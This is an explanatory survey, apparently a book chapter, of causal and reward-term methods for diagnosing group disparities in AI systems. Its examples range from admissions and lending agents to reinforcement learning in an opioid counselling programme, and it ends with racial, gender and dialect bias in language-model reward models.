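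This reply works for the direct effect. Someone could have changed the sex on a Berkeley application form and left the rest alone, and the developer of an AI system can change one input and rerun it. But the reply doesn't cover the indirect effect, because applicants choose a department before anyone reads the form. Fawkes and colleagues make a similar point about law school. If the question is whether a woman would get in with "male" on her form, it makes no sense to also change her college grades and admission test score, because she earned them before she applied.

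Race raises a further problem. Birth sex is nearly random, so researchers can loosely treat it as a natural experiment in a whole population, but a child's race is related from birth to the family's wealth, education and neighbourhood. The most common view in the social sciences is that race is a social category that cannot be separated from these circumstances, which makes it unclear what a counterfactual should hold fixed. If race is instead a separate trait, these circumstances are not its effects, and a simple comparison between groups mixes their effects with those of race. Fawkes and colleagues left race out of their formal analysis for this reason.

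For department choice, at least, an analyst can ask the more practical question of what would happen if women applied to engineering and English in the same proportions as men. A recruitment campaign could bring that about without changing anyone's sex. If nothing unmeasured links department choice to admission, the gap of 0.24 in the constructed example again closes.

### Fair paths and worse policies

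Nilforoshan and colleagues instead object to using causal definitions of fairness as rules for a decision system. They imagine a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and scores. The college decides that race may not influence admission through the test score, except where the score reflects real preparation. They prove that, in this example, the only policy that satisfies the requirement for every combination of race and score is to admit everyone with the same probability.

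The argument starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance across the scores they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it is the maximum. If every score was possible, everyone in the other group must also have the best chance, and the same argument applied to that group shows that everyone in the first group must too. If the college also considered age, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

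The paper also proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that everyone in a broad class of decision-makers would prefer. The class includes people who weigh graduation and diversity differently, but not people who value fair treatment for its own sake. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternatives produced both more graduates and more diversity. However, if race shifted every score by the same constant, the college could satisfy the requirement with a different cut-off for each group instead of a lottery. Weaker versions of path-specific fairness, which compare people on fewer characteristics, also don't require a lottery, though the resulting policies are still typically worse than the alternatives.

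The objection concerns fairness constraints on a policy, so anyone can still use path effects to describe a gap. But it affects what a developer should do next. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend putting the preference for diversity into the utility function and then choosing the best policy without a causal constraint. On that approach, a gap the college dislikes is a sign that its reward lacks a term.

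### When a path points to one reward term

For a single round of decisions, an effect along a path identifies a reward term only if no other term uses the information the path carries. The original admissions agent doesn't meet this condition because its supervision and funding terms both depend on the department. Suppose the university drops the supervision cost and raises the funding charge to 0.4 in engineering and 0.8 in English. Admissions stay the same, but now only the funding charge differs between departments. Removing that charge would close the gap, so the effect along the department path can be traced to it.

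A reward term can lead the agent to use information that is not in the term's formula. If the agent could not see applicants' scores and had to predict them, and knowing the department improved the prediction, the score term would reward the agent for using the department too. The developer would have to check what information each term rewards the agent for using, as well as the variables in its formula.

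Even when a path leads to one term, changing another may narrow the gap. If the university doubled the weight on scores and kept the new funding charge, the agent would admit 80% of engineering applicants and 60% of English applicants, and the gap would fall to 0.12. Scores have the same distribution in every group, so they did not create the gap, but their weight affects how much the funding charge matters. At Berkeley, the departments that rejected most applicants may have had few places. In that case, the way committees valued applicants did not cause the gap, and adding places in those departments would have done more to close it than changing how committees valued applicants.

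## Agents that act repeatedly: splitting a long-run gap into policy and environment

A university usually decides once about each applicant, but a bank may decide about the same customer every year, and each decision changes the customer's position the next time. Suppose an AI agent lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 4. Everyone who gets a loan repays it, which adds 1 point to their score. Scores also drift each year. Those below 4 fall by 1 point, those at 4 stay the same and those at 5 or more rise by 1 point. Urban customers start at 4 and rural customers at 3.

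In the first year, urban customers get a loan and reach a credit score of 5. In the second year, another loan and the drift each add a point, so they finish at 7. Rural customers never qualify and fall to 1. The gap grows from 1 point to 6 in two years, under a rule that ignores where people live. Mediation analysis would correctly attribute the second-year decisions entirely to credit scores, but the agent's own first-year decisions partly caused those scores.

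### Comparison with a policy that never lends

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure long-run disparity by qualification gain, the total change in a person's qualifications while a policy is in use. If V(π, urban) is an urban customer's total gain under policy π, the disparity is

C = E[V(π, urban)] − E[V(π, rural)]

If each point of credit score counts as one unit, C is 3 − (−2) = 5. To divide C, Lear and Zhang compare the real policy with two hypothetical ones. The first never treats anybody, which here means it never lends. In the second, a hybrid, people move between states as they do under the real policy, but each step counts only the gain they would have made without treatment at that step.

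| | Urban gain | Rural gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Hybrid | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Never lending | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The differences between the rows give three effects, which add up to C:

direct policy effect = 5 − 3 = 2

indirect policy effect = 3 − 2 = 1

spurious policy effect = 2

The direct effect is the two points that urban customers gain from their two loans. The indirect effect arises because the first loan raises their score to 5, and scores rise from there without help. The spurious effect is the gap that would open with no lending. Here "spurious" means that the policy plays no part, whereas in the last section it described an association through shared causes. C leaves out the initial 1-point gap, but Lear and Zhang also give a version that includes it, by imagining an earlier period in which both groups had the same qualifications.

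The environment's share of the gap depends on the baseline policy. If the agent lent to everybody, urban customers would still gain 3 points and rural customers would stay at 3, so the gap would be 3. Measured against that baseline, the environment accounts for 3 of the 5 points and the agent's policy for 2. If the baseline is never lending, the environment accounts for 2 points and the agent's policy for 3.

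The split also doesn't identify which reward term is responsible. Suppose the agent maximises the bank's profit over the two years, and a loan to someone with score x earns x in interest, less a capital charge of 3.1 and a handling fee of 0.4. Lending at a score of 3 then loses 0.5, so the agent refuses. Without the capital charge, it would lend to rural customers too, and C would fall from 5 to 3. Without the handling fee, lending at 3 would still lose 0.1 and nothing would change. As in the triage example, we can't tell from behaviour which term is responsible, because swapping the two amounts would leave the policy and all three effects unchanged.

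### Results in simulated lending

Lear and Zhang tested their approach in a widely used loan simulation. A borrower's score rises by 1 after repayment and falls by 1 after a default, and an unobserved drift adds −1, 0 or 1. They estimated repayment probabilities from two sets of real loan records. In two of the three settings, the disadvantaged group starts with lower scores on average. In the third, both groups start equal, but the disadvantaged group's scores are more likely to drift down.

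Lear and Zhang trained one agent to maximise profit with a penalty on the square of C. A second agent had a further penalty for violating benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan be equally likely to get one. Both agents ended with smaller disparities than three comparison methods, one of which maximised only profit. The first agent's profits were fairly competitive, while the second's tended to be lower. During training, the direct effect changed more than the indirect effect, and a heavier penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the direct effect further. Lear and Zhang show these results in graphs and do not state how large the reductions were.

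The disparity they measured also depends on how they score progress. They define the gain from x to x′ as x′³ − x³, scaled down, because they assume that progress is harder for people who are already well qualified. Before scaling, a rise from 2 to 3 counts as 19 units and a rise from 6 to 7 as 127. If everyone's score rose by one point, the measure would still show a disparity in favour of the group that started higher.

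Adding a penalty on C to the reward can shrink a gap whatever its cause, as Meta's bid adjustments can, so shrinking the gap this way doesn't identify the cause.

### Unfair dynamics and unfair decisions

In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the environment's contribution more narrowly. An environment has dynamics fairness if the protected attribute has no direct effect on the reward or the next state. Two people in the same state who receive the same decision then have the same prospects, whatever their group. The lending example meets this condition because scores drift in the same way for urban and rural customers. Deng and colleagues would therefore trace the gap to the groups' different starting scores and the agent's decisions, whereas Lear and Zhang's method assigns 2 of the 5 points to the environment alone.

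Their measure of disparity is the well-being gap, the difference between groups in expected future reward. It is the discounted sum of the reward gaps at each step, and each of these splits into a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect:

well-being gap = Σ γᵏ [NDE(R at step t + k) + NIE(R at step t + k)]

The direct effect at a given step has the same formula as the direct effect of sex on admission in the last section, except that the reward replaces admission, and the state and decision together replace the department. The direct effect on the next state works the same way, and both assume no hidden common causes. A non-zero result shows that the dynamics are unfair, but they can also be unfair when the result is zero, because opposite effects in different states can cancel.

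The indirect effect still combines the state people are in with the decisions they receive. Deng and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the agent's decisions only when the dynamics are fair and the groups are currently in the same state. If the dynamics are unfair, they argue, identical decisions will generally leave a gap in well-being, and closing it requires treating the disadvantaged group differently.

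The direct effect can account for most of the gap even when the direct influence is no stronger than the others. In one of their examples, the reward is either 1 or 0, and its probability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Group, state and decision carry equal weight, and each differs by about 1 between the groups. With weights of 0.1, their formulas put the direct effect at about a third of the gap (31–36%, depending on a constant that sets the general level of rewards). With weights of 3, they put it at 59–95%. The share is larger because the curve flattens near its top and the calculation adds the direct effect first, where the curve is steeper.

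To test their formula, Deng and colleagues simulated an agent that sends resources to two sites with problems such as rat infestations. They varied one site's advantage over the other, using 64 environments for advantages in the reward and 64 for advantages in the next state. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when neither site had an advantage and grew with the size of the advantage. They also built a planning method that checks dynamics fairness and then decides whether the groups need different treatment. Averaged over five runs, it earned slightly less reward than a planner without fairness constraints but had a considerably smaller well-being gap.

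In the second simulation, which concerns loans, each group's reward is the interest it pays minus the cost of its defaults. The "well-being gap" is therefore the difference in the bank's profit from the two groups, which may be a poor measure of how the borrowers fare.

### Effects that arrive later

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of an effect can be delayed. It splits the difference in average outcome between two policies, rather than two groups, into four parts. Two parts are the effects of the current action on the current outcome, directly and through a mediator. The other two are the corresponding effects of past actions, which influence the current outcome by changing the person's current state.

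The data come from a six-month study of 1,565 medical interns, whose phones showed a wellness message on a random 75% of days. The outcome was the intern's mood, the mediators were steps and hours of sleep, and the state was the previous day's mood. Compared with sending nothing, the messages lowered the average mood score by 0.100 (standard error 0.041). Delayed direct effects accounted for 0.085 of this drop, and delayed effects through steps and sleep accounted for 0.008. The immediate effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A policy that took the previous day's mood into account had an estimated effect of +0.090, again mostly delayed.

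A test that measured only each day's mood after that day's message would have missed nearly all of this. Similarly, an auditor who compares groups only on the day of each decision may miss a growing gap between them.

### The same decision in either group

Another approach is to remove the protected attribute's influence on decisions instead of measuring its effect on outcomes. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to repeated decisions. At every step, a person must have the same chance of each action as they would have had in the other group, given the same past actions. Because the definition holds past actions fixed, it doesn't require the agent to make up for earlier unfair decisions. The paper also describes a stricter version that does require this, but it lowers expected reward.

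They apply it to PowERED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, an AI agent chose between a short recorded call, a longer recorded call and 20 minutes with a counsellor, based partly on the patient's reported pain. Research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so an agent that relies on reported pain may give them less time with counsellors, even if it has no record of ethnicity.

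The method estimates what each patient would have reported in each group. Suppose average pain is 5 in one group and 6 in the other. A patient from the first group who reports 4 is 1 below average, so their counterpart in the second group would report 5. A patient from the second group who reports 5 has a counterpart in the first who would report 4. The policy receives the pair (4, 5) for both patients, so it must treat them alike. In later weeks, the method estimates each new state from the estimated previous one, so errors can carry forward. It also replaces each reward with an average over the groups.

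The method makes three main assumptions:

- No unmeasured factor affects both the agent's action and what follows. This holds in PowERED because the agent used only recorded information.
- Given the current state, the action and the group, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state.
- Individual variation adds to the group's expected value. A patient who is 1 point below average in one group would also be 1 point below in the other.

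*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the last assumption, requiring only that a patient keep the same rank. Someone at the 30th percentile of pain among comparable patients in one group would be at the 30th percentile in the other, even if pain scores are more spread out there.

Both teams tested their methods on the 207 PowERED patients whose treatment an AI agent had chosen. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed. In the 2025 study, this share was 39–61% when the policy used the protected attribute, 8–21% when it did not, and 6–16% with the new method. The 2026 study reports these shares:

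| | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute used | 45% | 35% | 66% | 46% |
| Attribute left out | 17% | 13% | 6% | 17% |
| Additive method (2025) | 14% | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Rank method (2026) | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Leaving out the attribute achieved most of the reduction. For sex, the rank method did slightly worse than leaving out the attribute, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that estimation errors outweighed the little unfairness that remained. They also acknowledge that the true counterfactuals are unknown in real data, so they calculated the scores from their own method's estimates, which may favour that method.

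The data offer little evidence about how much value a policy loses by being fair. In the 2025 study, policies that used the protected attribute had an estimated value of about 57, and choosing calls at random scored between 56.5 and 56.7. Since even random choice lost so little value, a fair policy could hardly have lost much.

Neither method identifies a faulty reward term. The PowERED reward in these analyses has only one term, 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk score for that week. Even with several terms, a counterfactually fair policy could leave a gap in outcomes, because the same decision may help one group more than another.

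### Splitting value by reward term

Reward decomposition assigns amounts to individual reward terms by having the agent keep a separate estimate of the future reward it expects from each one. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first used the method to speed up learning and later to explain an agent's choices, for example in a chart with a bar for each type of reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends it to show when each term's reward arrives.

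MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the result that makes this possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of terms, the value of a fixed policy is the same weighted sum of the values of the terms. This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

V = E[Σ γᵗ (w1·r1 + w2·r2)] = w1·V1 + w2·V2

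The gap in value between two groups therefore also splits by term:

V(younger) − V(older) = w1·[V1(younger) − V1(older)] + w2·[V2(younger) − V2(older)]

Suppose a counselling programme's reward has two terms, pain relief and reduced risk of misuse, each with weight 1. The agent can offer each patient one live call, early or late. The table gives the expected undiscounted totals over the whole programme.

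| | Pain term | Risk term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient, early call | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Younger patient, late call | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Older patient, early call | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Older patient, late call | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy is to call everyone early. The gap in value is 9 − 6 = 3. The pain term contributes 4 − 5 = −1 to this gap, and the risk term contributes 5 − 1 = 4. The risk term seems to account for more than the whole gap, while the pain term seems to narrow it.

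### Why the split does not predict an ablation

Suppose the developer removes the risk term and retrains the agent. Early calls still give both groups more pain relief, so the agent makes the same decisions, patients have the same results, and the gap measured by the original two terms is still 3. If the developer removes the pain term instead, the agent calls younger patients late, because the risk term gives them 6 for a late call and 5 for an early one. Their total on the original two terms falls to 7, and the gap shrinks to 1. Removing the pain term therefore narrows the gap, even though the term had seemed to be narrowing it, but only by making younger patients worse off.

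The split describes the rewards that people generate under the current policy, but an ablation can change that policy. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because changing the reward weights doesn't show what to expect once the agent has optimised for the new ones.

Changing a weight can change the gap in value without changing anyone's treatment. If the developer halves the weight of the risk term, the gap becomes −1 + 2 = 1, although every patient still gets an early call and the same benefit from it. Potential shaping can also change the gap without changing treatment when the groups start in different states, because it shifts each person's value by an amount that depends on their starting state.

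The split also applies only to a gap in reward. In the lending example, the disparity to be explained is in credit scores, which are not part of the bank's profit. The bank earns 2 from each urban customer over two years and nothing from rural customers. Interest contributes 9 to this gap, the capital charge −6.2 and the handling fee −0.8. The capital charge is the reason rural customers can't get a loan, but it seems to favour them in this breakdown because the bank pays it only on urban loans.

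For questions about decisions, MacGlashan and colleagues propose a different measure called influence, the distance between the action the best policy takes in a given state and the action the best policy optimised without the term would take. In the counselling example, the risk term has no influence on either group, and the pain term influences only the calls to younger patients. Calculating influence exactly would require an ablation, so in practice they compare one small step of improvement with and without the term. This takes much less computation, but it relies on values calculated as if the agent's later decisions will follow the current policy.

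They used influence to diagnose why a simulated two-legged robot stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. They therefore retrained the robot with the weight of that penalty lowered to 0.01 and raised gradually to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the robot made more progress early on, which confirmed that the penalty mattered.

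The agent's predictions of future reward from individual terms can also be wrong. In a simulated moon landing, the agent sometimes predicted a positive future reward from the crash penalty, which can never be positive. Such errors may be worse for a small group, because the agent has less experience with it. An auditor with records of each term's rewards can add up what each group actually generated instead of relying on the agent's predictions.

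### Combining the two approaches

A combined analysis would divide a gap by both causal route and reward term. The closest published work may be *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adapts a trained policy without retraining it and keeps separate rewards for different stakeholders, types of resource or groups of users. Separating rewards by user group shows who gains, but it doesn't show which of the designers' aims caused the difference.

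For a fixed policy, the mathematics of a combined split is simple. Deng and colleagues' direct effect is an average of rewards, so it splits by term too:

NDE(R) = w1·NDE(r1) + w2·NDE(r2)

The same holds for the indirect effect. If the younger and older patients in the counselling example start in the same state, the whole gap comes from the environment, because everyone gets the same call. The analysis would then attribute −1 to the environment's effect on pain and +4 to its effect on risk, but ablating the risk term would still change nothing.

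A more useful combination is to remove a term, retrain the agent and repeat the causal split. In the lending example, removing the capital charge gives rural customers loans in both years, so each group gains two points directly from its loans. The direct policy effect falls from 2 to 0, while the indirect effect stays at 1 and the spurious effect at 2. Removing the charge would therefore eliminate 2 of the 5 points, and the bank would have to address the other 3 another way, such as by offering rural customers larger or more frequent loans.

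This requires either permission to run the new policy on real people or a simulator that predicts how they would respond to it. Wang and colleagues trained such a simulator on the PowERED records to compare fairness methods. A developer could use a similar one to compare rewards if the original programme made each kind of call often enough for the simulator to predict its effects.

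## Reward models for language models: dialect and demographic wording

A developer could remove either term of the counselling programme's reward and see what changed, but language models usually learn from a reward with no listed terms. A second network, the reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and returns one score. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well. If the score depends on the race, sex or dialect that a prompt reveals, the language model may learn to treat users differently.

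### Training on pairs of answers

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people prefer. Most reward models then use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

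Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the preferred answer being chosen over the other. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 2, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same P and loss, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data.

The data therefore determine score differences between answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Such data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Two prompts that differ only in the user's race have the same problem, because people compare answers only within each prompt. The constants are not random, because one network scores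 every prompt. They depend on what the network learned before and how it generalises from other prompts, and the comparisons do not correct them.

This gap in the data need not matter during training. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers and the reward model scores them. GRPO then standardises the scores within the group:

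(score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose three answers score 3, 4 and 5 when the prompt mentions a black user. Their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the same answers score 3.24, 4.24 and 5.24 when the prompt mentions a white user, their standardised scores do not change.

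The difference in scores matters more in other uses. For example, a developer who kept only answers scoring above 4.1 as training data would keep the middle answer for the white user and discard the identical answer for the black user.

### The same answer for a different user

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt's demographic wording changes the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely available reward model. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. Following a policy developed with domain experts, a language model labelled 1,737 of the pairs "invariant", meaning that both versions should get the same advice, as with a request for cooking instructions. Requests for notable female or male filmmakers were not in this group.

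The researchers had a language model write 16 answers to each invariant prompt. They kept the answers in which their software found no racial or gendered words to swap, and scored each under both versions of the prompt. The table gives the score under the white or male prompt minus the score under the black or female prompt.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
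| Answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |

The white prompt produced the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons by race, and the male prompt in 73.8% of those by gender.

Demir and colleagues split each difference into two parts. Let c be the average gain from moving any answer to the white or male prompt, and let b be a bonus for matching an answer with the prompt it was written for. Answers written for the white prompt then differ by c + b and answers written for the black prompt by c − b, so

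race: c = (0.331 + 0.153)/2 = 0.242 and b = (0.331 − 0.153)/2 = 0.089

gender: c = (0.379 + 0.088)/2 = 0.234 and b = (0.379 − 0.088)/2 = 0.146

The constant preference is thus about 0.24 in both cases, and the own-prompt bonus is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. (The values of c differ slightly from the overall averages, probably because the two prompts did not supply equal numbers of usable answers.)

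GRPO cancels the constant preference but learns from the own-prompt bonus. Suppose a language model can give two answers to a question about saving money, one written for a white user and one for a black user:

| | Answer written for a white user | Answer written for a black user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions a white user | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| Prompt mentions a black user | 4.00 | 4.10 |

Both answers score higher under the white prompt, but that difference has no effect on training. The first answer scores higher than the second when the user is white and lower when the user is black, so GRPO makes the model's answers to the two users more different. The gaps are only 0.08 and 0.10, but GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so with only these two answers, any gap, however small, would have the same effect on training. In a larger group, the bonus matters most when the answers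 would otherwise score about the same.

The two averages may understate what GRPO can learn. Ignoring the sign, the typical difference by race was 0.508, about twice the net difference of 0.24, so changing the prompt raised some scores by much more than 0.24 and lowered others. The published averages don't show how much of this variation is among answers to the same prompt, which would affect training, and how much is between pairs of prompts, which would cancel out.

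### Training with a frozen reward model

Demir and colleagues then trained a language model on these scores. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, without updating the reward model. They tested each trained model on pairs it had not seen.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, judging by its scores on new prompts that did not mention people, but it also widened the gaps between groups. In one test, DiscrimEval, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ in race or sex. The gap between groups in the model's tendency to answer yes grew during training and ended larger than under any of the four remedies the researchers tried.

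Three other language models scored the open-ended answers on four criteria: whether the advice, the tone and the user's assumed ability would be the same for another group, and whether the answer made unrequested remarks about the group. The model trained with ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the same model seemed less biased than before training, so a developer who used only BBQ would have missed the problem.

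The researchers used each group's prompt to compare the scores of answers written for that group with the scores of answers written for the other group, after swapping words such as "she" and "he". Before GRPO, the two sets had almost the same distribution of scores. Afterwards, the answers written for the prompt's own group scored higher, as expected from the own-prompt bonus.

The four remedies all compare the two versions of a prompt during training, which ordinary GRPO never does:

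| Remedy | Change to training | Main faults left in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises differences in next-word probabilities | Inserted demographic phrases, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages an answer's scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of commentary on the user's group |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Penalises a difference between the two sets of answers in average score | Different advice, and remarks about identity for one group only |
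| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Makes the same comparison with both sets scored under one prompt | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

A model trained with Response Matching still gave different savings advice by race. Its answers to a white user and a Black user both recommended retirement accounts, but the answer to the white user also recommended taking an employer's matching pension contributions and consulting a financial adviser, while the answer to the Black user recommended looking for workshops at Black-led nonprofits and churches.

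Reward Expectation Matching has a different weakness. If μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to the two prompts, it adds the penalty

½(μ − μ′)²

Scores under different prompts have no common scale. If the model gave both users identical answers, the constant preference would still make μ and μ′ differ by about 0.24. The penalty would then push the model to write lower-scoring answers for one user and higher-scoring answers for the other, although there was no disparity to correct. The transformed version avoids this by swapping the demographic words and scoring both sets under the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The judges scored this version highest.

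All the runs reached similar helpfulness scores. Each remedy slowed the growth of the gaps, but none returned them to their starting level. Even with the transformed version, answers written for the prompt's own group scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than the swapped ones. Doubling that version's penalty weight reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered the helpfulness scores and the judges' ratings. The researchers also tried training on a mixture that included requests where the user's group matters, with a remedy applied only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores improved, but the DiscrimEval gap ended as large as under ordinary GRPO.

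### What the training experiment isolates

Only GRPO training changed the model during the ordinary run, so training on this reward caused the gaps to grow. It is less certain that the own-prompt bonus caused all of the growth, because no run used a reward model that ignored the user's group.

Reward Symmetrization comes close. For an answer y with no demographic words, it replaces the score with

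½[r(x, y) + r(x′, y)]

where x and x′ are the two versions of the prompt. This value is the same for both users, so the own-prompt bonus disappears for such answers. Since the gaps still grew, something else probably contributed.

The reward model may give high scores to remarks about the user's group, whatever that group is. Reward Symmetrization would not remove that incentive, because it changes "as a black person" in the answer to "as a white person" before scoring it under the white prompt. Demir and colleagues suspect that this incentive is why the method produced so much commentary. The language model may also have learned associations with race and sex before the experiment, which the first round of fine-tuning hid and training for fuller answers brought out. Deleting the user's group from the prompt before scoring would help to separate these explanations. If the gaps still grew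 just as much, the reward model's reaction to the prompt could not be the main cause.

The experiment covers one reward model, one small language model and two comparisons between groups. Its measures show that the model treats the groups differently, but a difference in tone or advice does not show which group is worse off. The judges' scores are also noisy. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.26 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most ratings were near the top of the range. Labelling a pair invariant is also a judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. If a pair marked invariant called for different advice, some of the own-prompt bonus would be justified.

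### Dialect in prompts and answers

A user's writing can reveal their demographic group even if they never state it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English and on the mainstream English associated with white Americans. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Every model identified the better answer less often after the translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. For example, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model ranked a refusal first in mainstream English but the answer "1234" first in the translation.

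The lack of a common scale doesn't affect this test, because both answers belong to the same prompt. GRPO would therefore learn from the ranking errors found here. The same is true of a test that kept the prompt in African American English and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 reward models gave mainstream answers higher scores on average, so training on these scores would encourage a language model to answer in mainstream English even when the user doesn't write in it. Some users may prefer mainstream answers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't.

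Unnatural translations may explain part of the preference for mainstream answers. Human raters scored one translation method 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 human-written texts with mainstream versions, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. But most of these texts were tweets, and the researchers scored them with a blank prompt, so they are a poor match for a chatbot's answers.

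Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems with known correct answers, keeping the answer fixed and changing the dialect of the question. A positive number means the correct answer scored higher when the question was in mainstream English.

| Type of problem | Mainstream minus African American English |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
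| Planning | −0.14 |

All the differences were small compared with the spread of the scores, and the difference for maths was not statistically significant. Elle concludes that reward models do not apply a uniform penalty to African American English. They also do not simply give its vocabulary lower scores. When Elle scored single words and word fragments as answers to a fixed question, those found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts.

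The figures in the table compare the same answer under two prompts, but Bradley–Terry training does not determine how rewards compare across prompts. GRPO would cancel any part of the 0.43 that applies equally to every answer to a question. If the figures were mostly constants of this kind, their sign would be expected to change with the task, though a real bias could also vary with the task. Elle scored only the correct answers and trained no language models, so the results cannot show which explanation is right. Scoring several right and wrong answers to each question in both dialects would show whether the dialect changes how the answers rank.

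### Identity statements in the answers

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical answers. One reward model, trained on votes from a legal advice forum, ranked the "woman" version above the "man" version about 90% of the time and the "black" version above the "white" version about 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

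These preferences run in the opposite direction to those Demir and colleagues found for white and male prompts, but the results do not conflict. The two studies used different reward models, and the identity statement describes whoever is answering in one study and the user in the other.

The bias seems to come mainly from the preference data used in training. Kumar and colleagues compared seven base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. Before preference training, the base models differed in which identity statements they favoured. After training on discussions from the same website, they favoured similar ones. Reward models trained on another company's dataset of machine-written answers showed a different pattern, and usually ranked answers with no identity statement first.

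By contrast, the dialect gaps that Elle measured depended on the base model. In one family of reward models, the gap went from +0.41 to −0.19 when the developers started from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The mathematics of training may explain why the two studies differ. Kumar and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, where preference data can override what the base model learned, whereas Elle compared different prompts, where the data leave the base model's constants in place.

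To reduce the effect of identity statements, Kumar and colleagues added copies of the training pairs with randomly chosen statements attached and kept people's original preferences. The reward model's accuracy then depended much less on the statements, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. Training with racial statements also made the model somewhat less sensitive to gendered ones.

Reward models for images have a similar problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds that race and gender predict the scores of images that differ only in those features. When developers optimise an image generator against such scores, it depicts people from particular groups more often, even if the prompt does not mention race or gender.

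### Adding a fairness constraint to the reward

Another approach is to constrain the reward model while it learns. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, calculate for each group i the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred:

q(i) = E[P(y⁺ beats y⁻) | group i]

They then minimise the usual loss plus a penalty that applies when q differs too much between groups. One version compares everyone, another compares cases the model ranked correctly or incorrectly, and a third compares people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. They call the third counterfactual fairness, but it compares groups of real people, unlike Kusner and colleagues' definition.

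The constant preference cancels out of q because P depends only on differences within a prompt. The constraint can also miss the own-prompt bonus. In the savings example, suppose raters preferred the answer written for a black user when the user was black and the other answer when the user was white. A reward model that gave each preferred answer a probability of 0.6 would have q = 0.6 for both groups and satisfy the constraint exactly, but it would still teach a language model to give the two users different advice.

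Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a language model trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error. The proof relies on the claim that a reward violating the constraint less cannot lead to a policy that violates it more. The theorem may not extend to the content of answers, since a reward can satisfy the constraint and still favour different advice, as in the savings example.

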